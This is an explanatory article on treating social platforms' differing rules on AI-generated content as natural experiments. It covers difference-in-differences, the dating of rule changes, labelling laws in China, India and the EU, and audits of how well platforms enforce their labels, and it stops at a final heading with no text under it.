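# Platforms' Differing Rules on AI-Generated Content as Natural Experiments

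## How a rule change on a platform can serve as an experiment

Online platforms have different rules for AI-generated content, which is text, images, audio or video made wholly or largely with generative AI. Some ban it, some require a label, some show it to fewer people, and they changed their rules at different times. Researchers use these differences to estimate the effects of each kind of rule, such as whether a ban drives creators away or a label reduces a video's views. They rarely get to choose which platform adopts which rule, so they look for a natural experiment, a change that they did not assign and that affects some groups but not others. The unaffected groups give an idea of what would have happened without the change.

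### Bans, labels, removal, demotion and loss of pay

A platform rule is a platform's stated policy on what people may post and how it treats those posts. In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected policy pages, help pages and announcements from 40 popular social media platforms in spring 2025. They found explicit rules on AI-generated content at 27 platforms, while the other 13 relied on their general rules. Only nine platforms defined AI-generated content, and their definitions differ. TikTok counts any image, video or audio generated or modified by machine learning. Pixiv, a Japanese site for illustrators, counts only work in which AI did all or most of the production. A drawing sketched by hand and coloured with AI could fall under TikTok's definition but not Pixiv's, so two platforms with the same rule may apply it to different posts.

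A ban forbids people to post AI-generated content at all. In January 2026 Bandcamp, where musicians sell directly to fans, banned music "generated wholly or in substantial part by AI", as quoted by Rolling Stone UK. Removal means taking down a post or closing an account, and a platform can do that without a ban. YouTube allows AI-generated videos, but according to *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule* (Gupta, 2026), it closed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers for mass-produced videos that had no human creative input.

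A disclosure rule requires the person posting to say that they used AI. A label is the notice that viewers see, and either the poster or the platform can add it. If creators ignore a disclosure rule, viewers may see no label. Since 2024, YouTube has labelled videos whose creators disclose AI use. In May 2026, under the changes described in its *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, YouTube also began adding the label itself when its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use that the creator has not disclosed.

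Demotion leaves content up but shows it to fewer people. Under the policy in Snap's *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight* (2026), wholly AI-generated videos became ineligible in July 2026 for recommendation on Spotlight, Snapchat's short-video feed. Creators can still upload them, but Snapchat no longer recommends them to people who do not follow the creator, as The Next Web's *Snapchat will no longer recommend AI-generated videos on Spotlight* explains. Loss of pay also leaves content up, but its creator stops earning from it. In July 2026 YouTube made it harder for channels built on repetitive AI-generated videos to qualify for revenue. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) distinguishes this change from a ban. Hutchinson's *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* (2026) reports that in December the company was excluding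 fully AI-generated tracks from the payouts that music subscriptions fund.

Platforms often combine these rules, which makes it harder to measure the effect of any one of them. YouTube says that a label alone does not change how it recommends a video or whether the video can earn money. By contrast, since 2 December 2026 Facebook and Instagram have required a label on realistic AI-generated content and limited the reach of posts that lack one (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). If views of AI-generated posts fall on YouTube after a label appears, viewers' reactions are a plausible cause. On Instagram, a fall could come from viewers avoiding labelled posts or from Meta limiting the reach of unlabelled ones, and total views cannot distinguish the two.

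### Who can randomise a rule

The cleanest way to learn what a label does would be to label posts at random and compare them with the unlabeled ones. Because chance alone would decide which posts got the label, any systematic difference between the two groups would come from the label. A platform can run this test because it controls the software that decides what each user sees. Outsiders cannot, and the company chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. Even a well-run internal test can miss how creators respond. If the platform labels posts for a random tenth of viewers, creators may barely notice, whereas a public rule that covers everyone may change what they make or where they post it.

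Researchers outside a platform can randomise what they control. In a survey experiment, they show some participants a post with a label and others the same post without it, then ask whether they believe it or would share it. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) note in *Drowning in AI Slop* that research on the effects of AI labels has relied mainly on user studies. These studies isolate well how a label affects people who have just been shown one, but on a real platform the label may never appear. Rijsbosch and colleagues had experts identify deepfakes (realistic fakes of existing people, places or events) among posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and only 33% of them carried a label applied by the platform. Surveys of viewers also can't show whether creators would stop posting.

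Some outsiders have run experiments on a live platform. In a large field experiment on Twitter, the economist Rafael Jiménez Durán reported hateful tweets, and Twitter deleted about 3.5% of them, compared with 2.1% of those he didn't report. He could choose which tweets to report but couldn't change Twitter's rules, so a researcher who wants to study a rule change has to wait for the company or a legislature to make one.

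### What the effect is, and two ways to miss it

The effect of a rule on a group is the group's outcome under the rule minus the outcome the same group would have had over the same period without it. Researchers with access to the data can observe only the first outcome, so every method for studying rule changes is a way of estimating the second. The methods differ in how believable their estimates are.

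Comparing a group with its own past can't separate a rule's effect from growth that was already under way. Facebook reported that views of original Reels, and time spent watching them, had roughly doubled in the second half of 2025, which Tubefilter (2026) relayed as a result of the company's crackdown on spammy, low-quality content. The crackdown may have contributed, but so would any growth in Reels viewing that had already begun. When Snap announced that it was ending recommendations for AI-generated videos, it also reported that the number of people contributing to Spotlight had risen more than 120% in a year. That rise came before the rule could have had much effect. If it continues, it will look like an effect of the rule in a before-and-after comparison.

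The past is an especially poor guide for AI-generated content because the supply is growing so fast. Deezer, a French music streaming service, was receiving 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day by April 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos*. When more tracks compete for the same listeners, the average track can lose plays even if no rule changes.

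Comparing two platforms at the same moment also does not, by itself, isolate a rule's effect. If AI-generated videos draw fewer views on a platform with labels than on one without, the difference may come from the platforms' audiences, recommendation software or creators, and it may have existed before the labels.

### Difference-in-differences with two platforms

Difference-in-differences combines the two flawed comparisons so that each corrects some of the other's error. In an invented example, platform A starts labeling AI-generated posts on a certain date and platform B, the comparison group, does not. The figures are average views per AI-generated post.

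| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform A (adds labels) | 1,000 | 850 | −150 |
| Platform B (no labels) | 900 | 870 | −30 |
| A minus B | 100 | −20 | **−120** |

The before-and-after comparison on A gives −150. The snapshot taken afterwards gives −20, which badly understates the change because A started out 100 views ahead. Difference-in-differences takes the change on A and subtracts the change on B:

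(850 − 1,000) − (870 − 900) = −150 − (−30) = −120

B, which had no labels, lost 30 views per post, so the method assumes that A would also have lost 30 and ended at 970. A actually ended at 850, which is 120 views, or about 12%, lower.

That step from 1,000 to 970 assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the rule, both groups would have changed by the same amount. The groups can start at different levels, so A's initial lead of 100 views is not a problem, but a difference in the direction or speed of their trends would bias the estimate. If A's audience was already tiring of AI-generated posts and views per post would have fallen by 100 anyway, A would have reached 900 without labels, and the true effect is only −50.

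The assumption that A and B would have changed alike must also specify whether "alike" means by the same number of views or by the same percentage. B lost 30 views, or 3.3%. Subtracting 30 views from A gives 970, and subtracting 3.3% gives 967, a small difference. If A had started at 10,000 views, the results would be 9,970 and 9,667, and the choice between them could decide the study's result. Researchers cannot check the assumption directly, because no one sees A without labels after the date. They can check whether A and B moved together before it, which would support the assumption but not prove it. When different groups come under the same kind of rule at different dates, known as staggered adoption, researchers need more elaborate versions of the same subtraction.

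The method also needs there to be no spillover, which means that A's rule must leave B alone. Suppose the labels drive some fans of AI-generated posts from A to B, where they add 20 views to each post. Without the labels B would have fallen to 850, a loss of 50, and A's missing number would be 950. The true effect is then −100, and the estimate of −120 is too large because the method has counted B's gain as part of A's loss. Both problems fit in one line:

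estimate = true effect + (A's change without the rule − B's change without the rule) − the rule's effect on B

### Where the method comes from: Reddit and NetzDG

Researchers first used this approach on platform moderation to study hate speech, in cases that predate generative AI. In 2015 Reddit, a site made up of user-run communities, closed several of them for harassment, including a fat-shaming forum with more than 150,000 subscribers and a racist one with more than 20,000. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) say that ideally Reddit would have picked the communities at random from a list of candidates. Since it had not, they built a comparison group by matching each of roughly 25,500 regular users of the two forums with a user of similar, surviving communities who had a comparable account age, score and number of posts. They then tracked how often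 both groups used a short list of hateful terms, which human raters had selected from words typical of the closed forums.

Hate-word use fell by at least 80% among the users who stayed on Reddit, while the matched users showed no such drop. The result is weaker on the longer word list, which the raters had not filtered. On that list, the gap between the racist forum's users and their matches shrank by 59%. Word lists also miss hatred expressed in new words, which people may adopt once a forum with its own slang has gone.

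Posting volume better illustrates why a comparison group matters. It fell after the closures among the forums' remaining users, but it fell just as much among the matched users. A before-and-after study would have attributed the drop to the closures.

Chandrasekharan and colleagues acknowledge that the people who stayed may differ from those who left, since about 21% of the fat-shaming forum's users stopped posting, against 10% of their matches. If the most hateful users left, part of the drop could reflect their departure and not a change in how anyone wrote. The researchers also assume that the closures did not alter the matched users' language. They write that if the closures had made those users more hateful, the estimate would be conservative, but a rise in the comparison group would make the measured drop larger than the true one, as B's extra 20 views did. This is less worrying because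 they found no significant rise in hate words in the communities that received the displaced users, though their design could not rule out that some of the hatred had moved to other websites.

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, allowed researchers to compare similar users on either side of a border. From January 2018 it required large social networks to delete clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. Andres and Slivko (2021), in *Combating Online Hate Speech*, compared Twitter followers of the far-right party AfD in Germany with followers of its Austrian counterpart, the FPÖ, who lived outside Germany. Both groups write in German and were subject to Twitter's own rules, so the comparison should cancel out the effects of those rules. In tweets about migration and religion, the intensity of hate, as scored by Google's Perspective software, fell by about 2 percentage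 points more in Germany, or 6% to 11% of the average. The number of hateful tweets fell by 11%, roughly one fewer per user every three months. The law may also have affected the comparison group, since users in Germany could report Austrian tweets, which would make the estimate too small.

Andres and Slivko collected the tweets in 2020, so they saw only those still online. They attributed the decline to users restraining themselves. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz also worked with surviving tweets, but in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (2024) they think their results reflect both restraint and deletion. That seems the safer reading of both studies.

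The comparison is between users in Germany who had posted more toxic tweets before the law and those who had posted fewer. The toxicity of refugee-related tweets fell by 19% among the most toxic quarter of users and by about 5% among AfD followers, and I trust the smaller estimate more.

People selected because their earlier tweets scored high tend to score lower later, with or without the law, which violates the parallel trends assumption. Following a party is a more stable trait.

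These designs are harder to apply to AI-generated content for two reasons. A researcher can roughly recognise hate speech from its words, but a good AI-generated image may show no visible sign of its origin, so even counting the affected posts requires software that makes mistakes. Platforms also tend to change several rules at once. Reddit closed each forum on a single day, but in May 2026 YouTube moved its AI label to a more prominent place and introduced automatic labelling in the same announcement, so comparing YouTube with another platform around that date would measure the combined effect of both changes.

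## Listing the rules and dating each change

A difference-in-differences study needs a date that separates "before" from "after" and a list of which platforms had the rule by then. Researchers compile both by hand from help pages, company blogs and news reports. Their table has one row for each rule change, because a platform can change its rules more than once. YouTube, for example, has separate rows for its 2024 disclosure rule, the automatic labels of May 2026 and the music labels of October 2026.

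### What to record about each rule

Each row needs to state which media the rule covers, how much of the work AI must have done, and whose posts it applies to. In March 2026 X, formerly Twitter, announced that people who posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing it would lose their share of its revenue for 90 days, and permanently if they did it again. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) calls the policy narrow because it applies only to creators enrolled in the revenue-sharing programme. A study that codes X as "requires labels" would count every unpaid user as subject to the rule, and averaging across all users would hide the effect on paid creators.

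The table should also record who has to act, which is the poster under a disclosure rule and the platform under automatic labelling. Since January 2024, developers on Steam, Valve's PC game shop, have had to declare their use of AI in a form, and Valve shows the declaration on the game's store page.

Platforms' AI labels differ in how visible they are. On realistic AI-generated videos, YouTube puts the label directly below the player, or on the video itself for Shorts, its short-video format. For animated or slightly altered videos, viewers have to expand the description to find it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, makes a similar distinction, according to its help page. Posts that its systems recognise as created with AI carry an "AI info" label, while for posts only edited with AI the notice is in a menu. Few people are likely to open that menu, so a study that pools the two kinds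 of post will understate the effect of a visible label.

The penalty for breaking the rule needs its own column. Gao and colleagues found that many platforms respond to an undisclosed AI-generated post only by adding the label themselves, and that five also penalise people who repeatedly fail to disclose. Where the platform only adds the label, a creator loses little by not disclosing.

Platforms do not choose the dates of their rule changes at random, so the reason for each change is worth recording too. X announced its rule during the war with Iran, when footage of the fighting was in demand. According to 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI-generated war footage* (2026), X stopped the payments but still let people share the videos. Once the fighting eases, people will post fewer war videos of every kind, and a before-and-after comparison would make the drop look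 like an effect of the rule. X users who were not paid for their posts make a better comparison group than users of another platform, because they were on the same site during the same war.

Meta's case is similar. In *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, responded to the spread of such videos in wartime by telling the company to write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content. Meta tightened its rules that December. If a growing problem prompts a rule, the outcome was already changing before the rule took effect, which violates the parallel trends assumption.

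### Forty platforms in spring 2025

The broadest starting list comes from Gao and colleagues' study of 40 platforms. They took 20 from an earlier study of moderation rules and the other 20 from a ranking of the thousand most popular websites. For each platform, they searched Google and the platform's help centre for terms such as "AI generated" and "deepfake", which gave an average of 7.6 starting links per platform. A scraper, a program that downloads web pages, worked outwards from those links and kept every page containing an AI-related word.

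The whole collection ran from April to June 2025 and produced 2,518 pages. Two researchers then checked each page independently and discarded duplicates and irrelevant material, such as descriptions of the AI that platforms use to recommend posts. That left 431 passages from 361 pages. The passages came from 29 platforms, two of which offered AI features without setting rules for AI-generated content. The remaining 27, about two-thirds of the sample, took six types of action:

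| Type of action | Platforms |
|---|---|
| Applying existing rules, such as those on impersonation, to AI-generated content | 25 |
| Requiring or encouraging disclosure, or adding labels | 18 |
| Teaching users about AI-generated content or letting them filter it | 17 |
| Controlling what the platform's own AI tools produce | 14 |
| Limiting pay for AI-generated content | 6 |
| Restricting its posting or sharing in other ways | 5 |

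These categories are too coarse to use directly as treatments. Of the 18 platforms in the second row, LinkedIn, Pinterest, X and XHamster did not ask posters to disclose AI-generated content and added labels themselves. The other 14 had disclosure rules that varied widely in strength. OnlyFans and Pixabay asked posters to disclose every AI-generated item. The rules on Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Vimeo and YouTube focused on realistic material, while Behance and Flickr only encouraged disclosure.

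The rules in the last row are just as mixed. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and Yelp, which publishes reviews of businesses, banned AI-generated posts. Medium, a blogging site, allowed them but did not recommend articles written wholly by AI, which counts as demotion. Pixabay and SoundCloud only held users responsible for having the rights to what they uploaded. Only two of the 40 popular platforms therefore had outright bans, which helps explain why studies of bans so often use smaller sites.

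Gao and colleagues note that their data are a one-time snapshot and that platforms may not follow their published policies. The snapshot shows which rules existed in June 2025 but not when most of them began, so on its own it cannot identify the period before each rule took effect. Because the researchers published their data, others could repeat the search and identify rules that changed between the two collection dates.

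Reddit is one of the 40 platforms, but volunteer moderators write separate rules for each of its communities. Lloyd and colleagues gathered the rules of more than 300,000 public communities. Few had a rule about AI, though the number that did more than doubled within a year.

Communities within one platform have an advantage over separate platforms for a natural experiment, since they share the same software and site-wide policies. Two drawing communities, one with an AI ban and one without, are far more alike than Instagram and Pixiv. But they also share users, so a ban in one may push AI-generated posts into the other. Moderators can also rewrite a rule at any time, so dating each change requires frequent copies of the rules page.

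### Art platforms from Lofter to Graffiti Kingdom

Art sites adopted opposing AI policies early, which makes them useful for studies that compare such policies. Lofter, a Chinese site for artists and fans, welcomed AI images and opened its own generator to the public on 6 March 2023. Shutterstock, which sells stock images, set up a fund in July 2023 to pay artists whose work it licensed as AI training data. DeviantArt has required a label on AI-generated work since June 2023. Pixiv had already gone further in October 2022, when it added a setting to mark works as AI-generated, let users filter them out of searches and gave them separate rankings.

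Among the stricter platforms, Cubebrush, a marketplace for digital artists, has accepted labelled AI-generated work since May 2025 but hides it from search and the shop. Graffiti Kingdom, a Chinese drawing community, banned AI-generated images on 22 February 2023 and said it would review earlier uploads.

Graffiti Kingdom's ban and Lofter's launch came 12 days apart, in the same country and during the same early wave of image generators. The shared timing and setting rule out many other explanations for a difference between the sites, but both sites changed, so neither can serve as an untreated comparison group for the other. Researchers studying how artists on these sites responded had to look for comparison groups within each site.

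A single scale from welcoming to hostile also hides combinations of policies. DeviantArt ranks in the middle because of its AI labels, but it runs its own image generator, DreamUp, as Lofter briefly did. Its artists may be reacting to the labels or to the generator.

### The large platforms up to December 2026

The 2025 snapshot is already out of date for several of the largest platforms. X then had no disclosure rule, and Meta's covered only photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, with images expressly exempt. Since 2 December 2026, Facebook and Instagram have required labels on realistic images too. Sunnetci (2026), in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*, reports that a creator whose post loses its reach can regain it by adding the label or winning an appeal. Facebook restricts the whole profile or Page after repeated failures to label,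 according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook expands AI disclosures*. The requirement is new for images, while for video Meta attached a firmer penalty to an old requirement, so pooling images and video would blur two different changes.

TikTok acted first among the big video platforms. Rijo (2026), in *AI disclosure label*, dates TikTok's label for creators to 19 September 2023. On 9 May 2024 TikTok also began reading Content Credentials, signed data that record how a file was made under an industry standard called C2PA, and it labels files that carry them automatically. LinkedIn relied on the same kind of signal in 2025. In Gao and colleagues' account, Reddit's only site-wide labelling requirement concerned political advertisements.

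The table below lists the main changes, with "by" where only the latest possible date is known.

| Date | Platform | Change | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | TikTok | Label that creators can apply | Poster |
| January 2024 | Steam | Declaration of AI use on a game's store page | Developer |
| March 2024 | YouTube | Disclosure rule for realistic content | Poster |
| May 2024 | Facebook, Instagram | "Made with AI" label | Poster and platform |
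| 9 May 2024 | TikTok | Automatic label based on Content Credentials | Platform |
| By June 2025 | LinkedIn | Automatic label without a disclosure rule | Platform |
| By June 2025 | Reddit | Label on political ads that contain AI-generated content | Advertiser |
| 3 March 2026 | X | Loss of pay for undisclosed AI-generated war videos | Paid creator |
| By 24 March 2026 | X | Automatic "Made with AI" label | Platform |
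| May 2026 | YouTube | Automatic label, in a more prominent place | Platform |
| October 2026 | YouTube | "AI" label on music | Platform |
| 2 December 2026 | Facebook, Instagram | Labels required on realistic images; unlabelled posts lose recommendations | Poster |

The YouTube music row comes from *YouTube labels AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026). It covers songs made primarily with generative AI, as identified by YouTube's own detection tools.

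### Announced, in force, enforced

Most rows in such a table should have three dates: when the platform announced the rule, when it took effect and when the platform began to enforce it. Instagram's rule for AI influencers shows how far apart these dates can be. In May 2026 Instagram introduced an "AI creator" label for accounts and said that using the label would not affect the distribution of their posts. It later told accounts that feature an AI-generated person to add a new label or lose recommendations, as MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* reports. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account* said only that accounts without the new label "may soon see limits to their reach." Creators knew about the penalty from that day, but not when it would start.

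Choosing the wrong date shrinks the estimate. Return to the invented platform A, whose labels cost each AI-generated post 120 views. Suppose A announces the labels, adds none for three weeks, and a researcher measures the twelve weeks after the announcement. Nine of those weeks contain the effect, so the average comes to

−120 × 9/12 = −90 views

Dating a change from its enforcement avoids this error but can introduce another. Creators may change what they post as soon as they hear of a rule, which puts part of their response in the "before" period. A common remedy is to leave out the weeks between announcement and enforcement, but this creates a longer gap in which other things can change. Measuring when enforcement actually began, and how much of the covered content it reached, is a separate task.

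Platforms make some changes without clearly announcing them. On 3 March 2026, Roboin's *What does "Made with AI" on X posts mean* (2026), an article on a small tech blog, described X's label as one that posters set themselves. Three weeks later, the same blog's *Why is "Made with AI" automatically added to my X posts* (2026) described uploading images made with various AI services and finding that X sometimes added the label by itself, whether or not the file carried C2PA data, and that users could not remove it. A study that ran from March to June and treated X's label as voluntary throughout would be wrong for most of that period. By November, X was preparing labels that also explain how someone had used AI, according to Hutchinson's *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (2026).

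Platforms also overwrite their rule pages. The Meta help page that exempts images gives its last update as "10 weeks ago", which is useless to anyone reading a saved copy. An undated Instagram help page still uses the wording "Made with AI", which Meta dropped in 2024. Archived copies partly solve the problem, because the change happened between the last copy with the old wording and the first with the new one. *Meta's Shifting Response to AI-Generated Misinformation* (Čejková, 2026) compares Meta's Community Standards over time and traces a gradual move from removing AI-generated misinformation to labelling it. A gradual move has no single date to put in a difference-in-differences table.

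News reports don't always establish when a rule changed. Rijo puts the start of YouTube's mandatory disclosure at 21 May 2025, but YouTube had already announced a requirement to disclose realistic AI-generated content in its March 2024 blog post introducing the label. The company's post is the better evidence. Where no first-hand source exists, a researcher can run the estimate with each reported date and check whether the result changes.

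Reversals are harder to handle. Lofter restricted its image generator to profile pictures the day after launch, took it offline a day later and apologised on 10 March. Artists' anger at the company may have lasted much longer than the tool did, so researchers have to decide whether they are measuring the effect of the tool or of its announcement. Lofter also promised a separate section for AI-generated work, which a table built from announcements would include even though no public evidence shows that it ever opened.

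Photographers complained in 2024 that Meta's first label, "Made with AI", appeared on real photographs they had only retouched, and in July Meta renamed it "AI info". According to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024), the new name went on exactly the same images, so a change in viewers' behaviour in July 2024 would come from the wording rather than from which posts were labelled. Meta revised the label again in September.

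### When a law binds every platform

A labelling law can remove the differences between platforms that these tables record. If platforms A and B must both label AI-generated posts from the same day, researchers can no longer use B to estimate what would have happened on A without labels. The law instead creates a contrast between countries, as Germany's NetzDG did between German and Austrian Twitter users. Three such laws now matter for AI-generated content, and they differ in whom they bind.

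China's measures are the strictest. The government issued them on 14 March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September 2025. They require both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata, and Gao and colleagues describe them as covering every kind of AI-generated content in any public online space. Comparing China with other countries is difficult because its large platforms are mostly separate from those used elsewhere, so the comparison is also between platforms. TikTok, for instance, does not operate in mainland China, where its owner runs a sister app, Douyin.

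India offers a cleaner contrast, since Instagram, YouTube and X all operate there. Its IT ministry published a draft in October 2025 that would have required labels to cover at least 10% of an image. It issued the final rules in February 2026, and they took effect on 20 February. Researchers could compare Instagram users in India with users elsewhere before and after that date. Some spillover would occur, because a video that an Indian creator labels can also reach viewers abroad. Some companies may also have adapted early, since the draft came out four months before the final rules.

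Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires companies that make AI generators to mark the output in a machine-readable form. It separately requires those who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes. This disclosure duty applies to businesses, as the title of Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU for companies* (2026) indicates, and does not cover someone who posts a deepfake for private purposes.

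The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the AI Act, changed the timetable shortly before the duties were due. The EU published it on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Generators launched on or after 2 August 2026 had to mark their output from that day, while those already on the market had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The delay did not apply to the deepfake duty, which ComplianceHub's *EU AI Act December 2 2026 legacy systems watermarking grace period expiry* treats as in force since August. According to FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation, content published before the start date does not need a label added afterwards. A study of European posts should therefore sort them by publication date, not viewing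 date.

Article 50 leaves more room for comparisons between platforms than China's measures do, because it requires the makers of AI tools, not platforms, to mark content. The same marked file can now be posted on a platform that reads the mark and on one that ignores it, and only the first will show viewers a label.

Facebook and Instagram began limiting unlabelled posts on 2 December 2026, which was also the deadline for older generators to start marking their output. A European study that starts its "after" period on that date will measure the effect of Meta's rule together with that of a possible rise in the number of marked files. Comparing Europeans with people elsewhere would not fully separate the two, because Meta may apply its rule in both places and a toolmaker may mark every file it produces, wherever the customer lives. The months between August and December are more promising,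 because only new generators had to mark their output then. Researchers can treat this as staggered adoption by AI tool, but only if they can tell which tool made an unmarked image.

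## Checking whether a rule was enforced

On 9 May 2024 TikTok began automatically labelling files that carried Content Credentials. Thirteen months later AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates recommendation systems, examined AI-generated videos in TikTok's search results and found only one label that TikTok had applied. Creators had added the rest. A difference-in-differences study that took 9 May 2024 as the start of automatic labelling would have compared a platform with almost no automatic labels to one with none. It would have found no effect, and readers could easily have concluded that viewers ignore labels.

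TikTok may have followed its rule, which called for automatic labels only on videos made with TikTok's own AI effects and files that still carried their Content Credentials. But viewers respond to what appears on the screen, so a study needs the enforcement rate, meaning how often the platform applies a rule to the content it covers. For labels, researchers can post their own AI-generated items and count how many the platform labels. A ban on AI-written text, such as Stack Overflow's, leaves no labels to count, so researchers use software to estimate how much AI-generated content remains.

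### How a label should travel from generator to viewer

Sora, OpenAI's video generator, adds Content Credentials to the videos it makes. These are signed records showing that AI made the video and which company's tool was used. A platform that receives the file should read the record, show viewers a label, and leave the record in place so that the next platform can do the same.

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes an October 2025 test of this path with a single clip. Reporters made the video with Sora, confirmed that the file carried the credentials and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, in a description they had to click to open, and the notice did not mention AI. All eight platforms stripped out the credentials, so if someone had downloaded the clip and posted it elsewhere, even a platform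 that reads credentials perfectly could not have detected them.

A label can also be missing because the generator marked the content in a format the platform doesn't read. The IPTC, a standards body for news media, explained the gaps in a March 2026 audit by comparing the marks that generators added with those that platforms could read. Google and OpenAI used Content Credentials but followed different versions of the standard, while Meta's image generator used an older kind of photo metadata. Instagram seemed to read only the older metadata and LinkedIn only Content Credentials. Pinterest read both but could not interpret Google's version. An Adobe executive who works on the standard told Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, that some platforms read the credentials but show viewers nothing.

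A file that has lost its record might still contain an invisible watermark that the AI company can detect. Since 2 August 2026, laws in California and the EU have pushed AI companies to offer the public a tool that checks for one. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* (2026) reports that seven of 13 companies had no such tool that month, and that only one company's tool recognised every test image from its own generator. A researcher comparing generators that began marking their output on different dates therefore cannot yet identify the origin of most images without a record.

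### The test-post audit

In a test-post audit, researchers post items they know to be AI-generated and count how many the platform labels or removes. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran one on 21 September 2026. They asked ten popular AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and a video of a person walking down a street. Some tools could make only one of the two, so this produced 17 files. They found machine-readable marks in 15 of the files. They then posted the files publicly from an empty account on Instagram, TikTok and X, and the videos on YouTube, without disclosing that AI had made them. After 24 hours they recorded which posts had a label, then deleted all the posts to limit how many people saw them.

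Leaving out the disclosure is deliberate, because it reproduces the case in which a creator breaks the rule and the platform has to notice.

Indicator had carried out the first large audit of this kind in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest labelled the highest share, 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool, while Google and Meta often missed content made with their own tools. In March 2026 Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The table compares that audit with the September one, with a dash where the audit did not cover the platform.

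| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | – |
| Pinterest | 67% | – |
| YouTube | about 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| X | – | 41% (7 of 17) |

These percentages depend heavily on which files the auditors chose. In March LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta, according to the IPTC. A test that drew equally on the three companies would give LinkedIn a rate of 67%. But if only a tenth of the AI-generated images people post on LinkedIn came from Meta's tool, and the rest came from the other two with their marks intact, the rate would be 90%. A better estimate would weight each tool's labelling rate by its share of real uploads, but nobody outside the platforms knows those shares.

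Instagram's jump from 14% to 82% is partly due to a change in the test, since the September files came from ten tools instead of three. The new test does not explain the whole jump, because Instagram labelled all five September files made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Meta seems to have started reading more kinds of mark during those six months. It did not change its labelling rules for ordinary posts then, so a table of announced rules would not show this change, even though the number of labels probably rose several times over.

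Chance also has a large effect on small audits. Ten labels out of 17 are compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 78%, so the September figures are too imprecise to rank TikTok against YouTube. The figures also go out of date quickly. Hutchinson reported that by 11 November X was testing a new automatic way to detect and tag AI-generated posts.

Bans and demotion are harder to test this way. Moderators often act on complaints, and a post from an empty account may attract too few viewers for anyone to complain. A test post also cannot show demotion, because hardly anyone would have seen it anyway.

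### Sampling what people post

Test files usually still carry the marks that identify them as AI-generated, but a creator who wants to pass off a fake as real can remove those marks. Auditors can check how much this matters by collecting ordinary posts, deciding by hand which are AI-generated, and counting how many of those the platform labeled.

For the AI Forensics report *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues checked enforcement in June 2025 using the top 30 search results on TikTok and Instagram for hashtags such as #trump, #health and #history in Spain, Germany and Poland. Two people coded each post independently, without seeing its caption or label, so that a label could not influence them. After a practice round, they disagreed on about 4% of posts. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-generated images or video. On Instagram, only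 13 posts did, and three of those had a label.

On 16 June, 58% of TikTok's AI-generated posts had neither a label nor a disclosure in the caption or hashtags, which TikTok also accepts. The report gives 41% for 26 June, but this may be the share that did have a label or disclosure. In its breakdown by country for that date, which counts each video once, that share was 62% in Spain, 45% in Germany and 23% in Poland, an average of a little over 40%. If 41% is the share that disclosed, about 59% of posts still had neither, almost the same as ten days earlier.

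TikTok reported labelling more than 4 million AI-generated videos in a year. Readers can infer little about enforcement from that count without knowing how many videos should have been labelled.

Rijsbosch and colleagues had both kinds of evidence for the same platforms, collected less than a month apart. The platforms labelled 61% of the test uploads but only 33% of the deepfakes found through searches on subjects such as war and elections. Creators who strip the marks probably account for part of the difference. The 33% figure relies on hand coding and has its own error, since the coders had found no clear sign of AI in five posts that carried the platform's AI label. They may well have missed the most convincing fakes, labelled or not.

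A platform can also put a label where few people see it. In the same study's larger sample of 10,722 posts, only 60% of Instagram's labels were visible without opening the post's description, compared with 82% on YouTube and 100% on TikTok and X. If the 60% figure also held for the uploads that Instagram labelled, viewers would have seen a label on about half of them.

Kuipers (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, collected more than 12,000 videos with AI-related hashtags and checked a sample against each platform's guidelines. TikTok often left off labels that its rules required, while YouTube often labelled videos that its rules did not cover. A study that used those YouTube videos as its comparison group would have labelled videos in both groups.

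Sorting labelled posts by upload date can help show when enforcement began. On YouTube, the labelled share rose sharply among videos uploaded from July 2026, shortly after the company introduced its own detection system in May. A surge in AI-generated uploads could produce the same pattern, so the rise supports the May date but doesn't prove it.

### What partial enforcement does to an estimate

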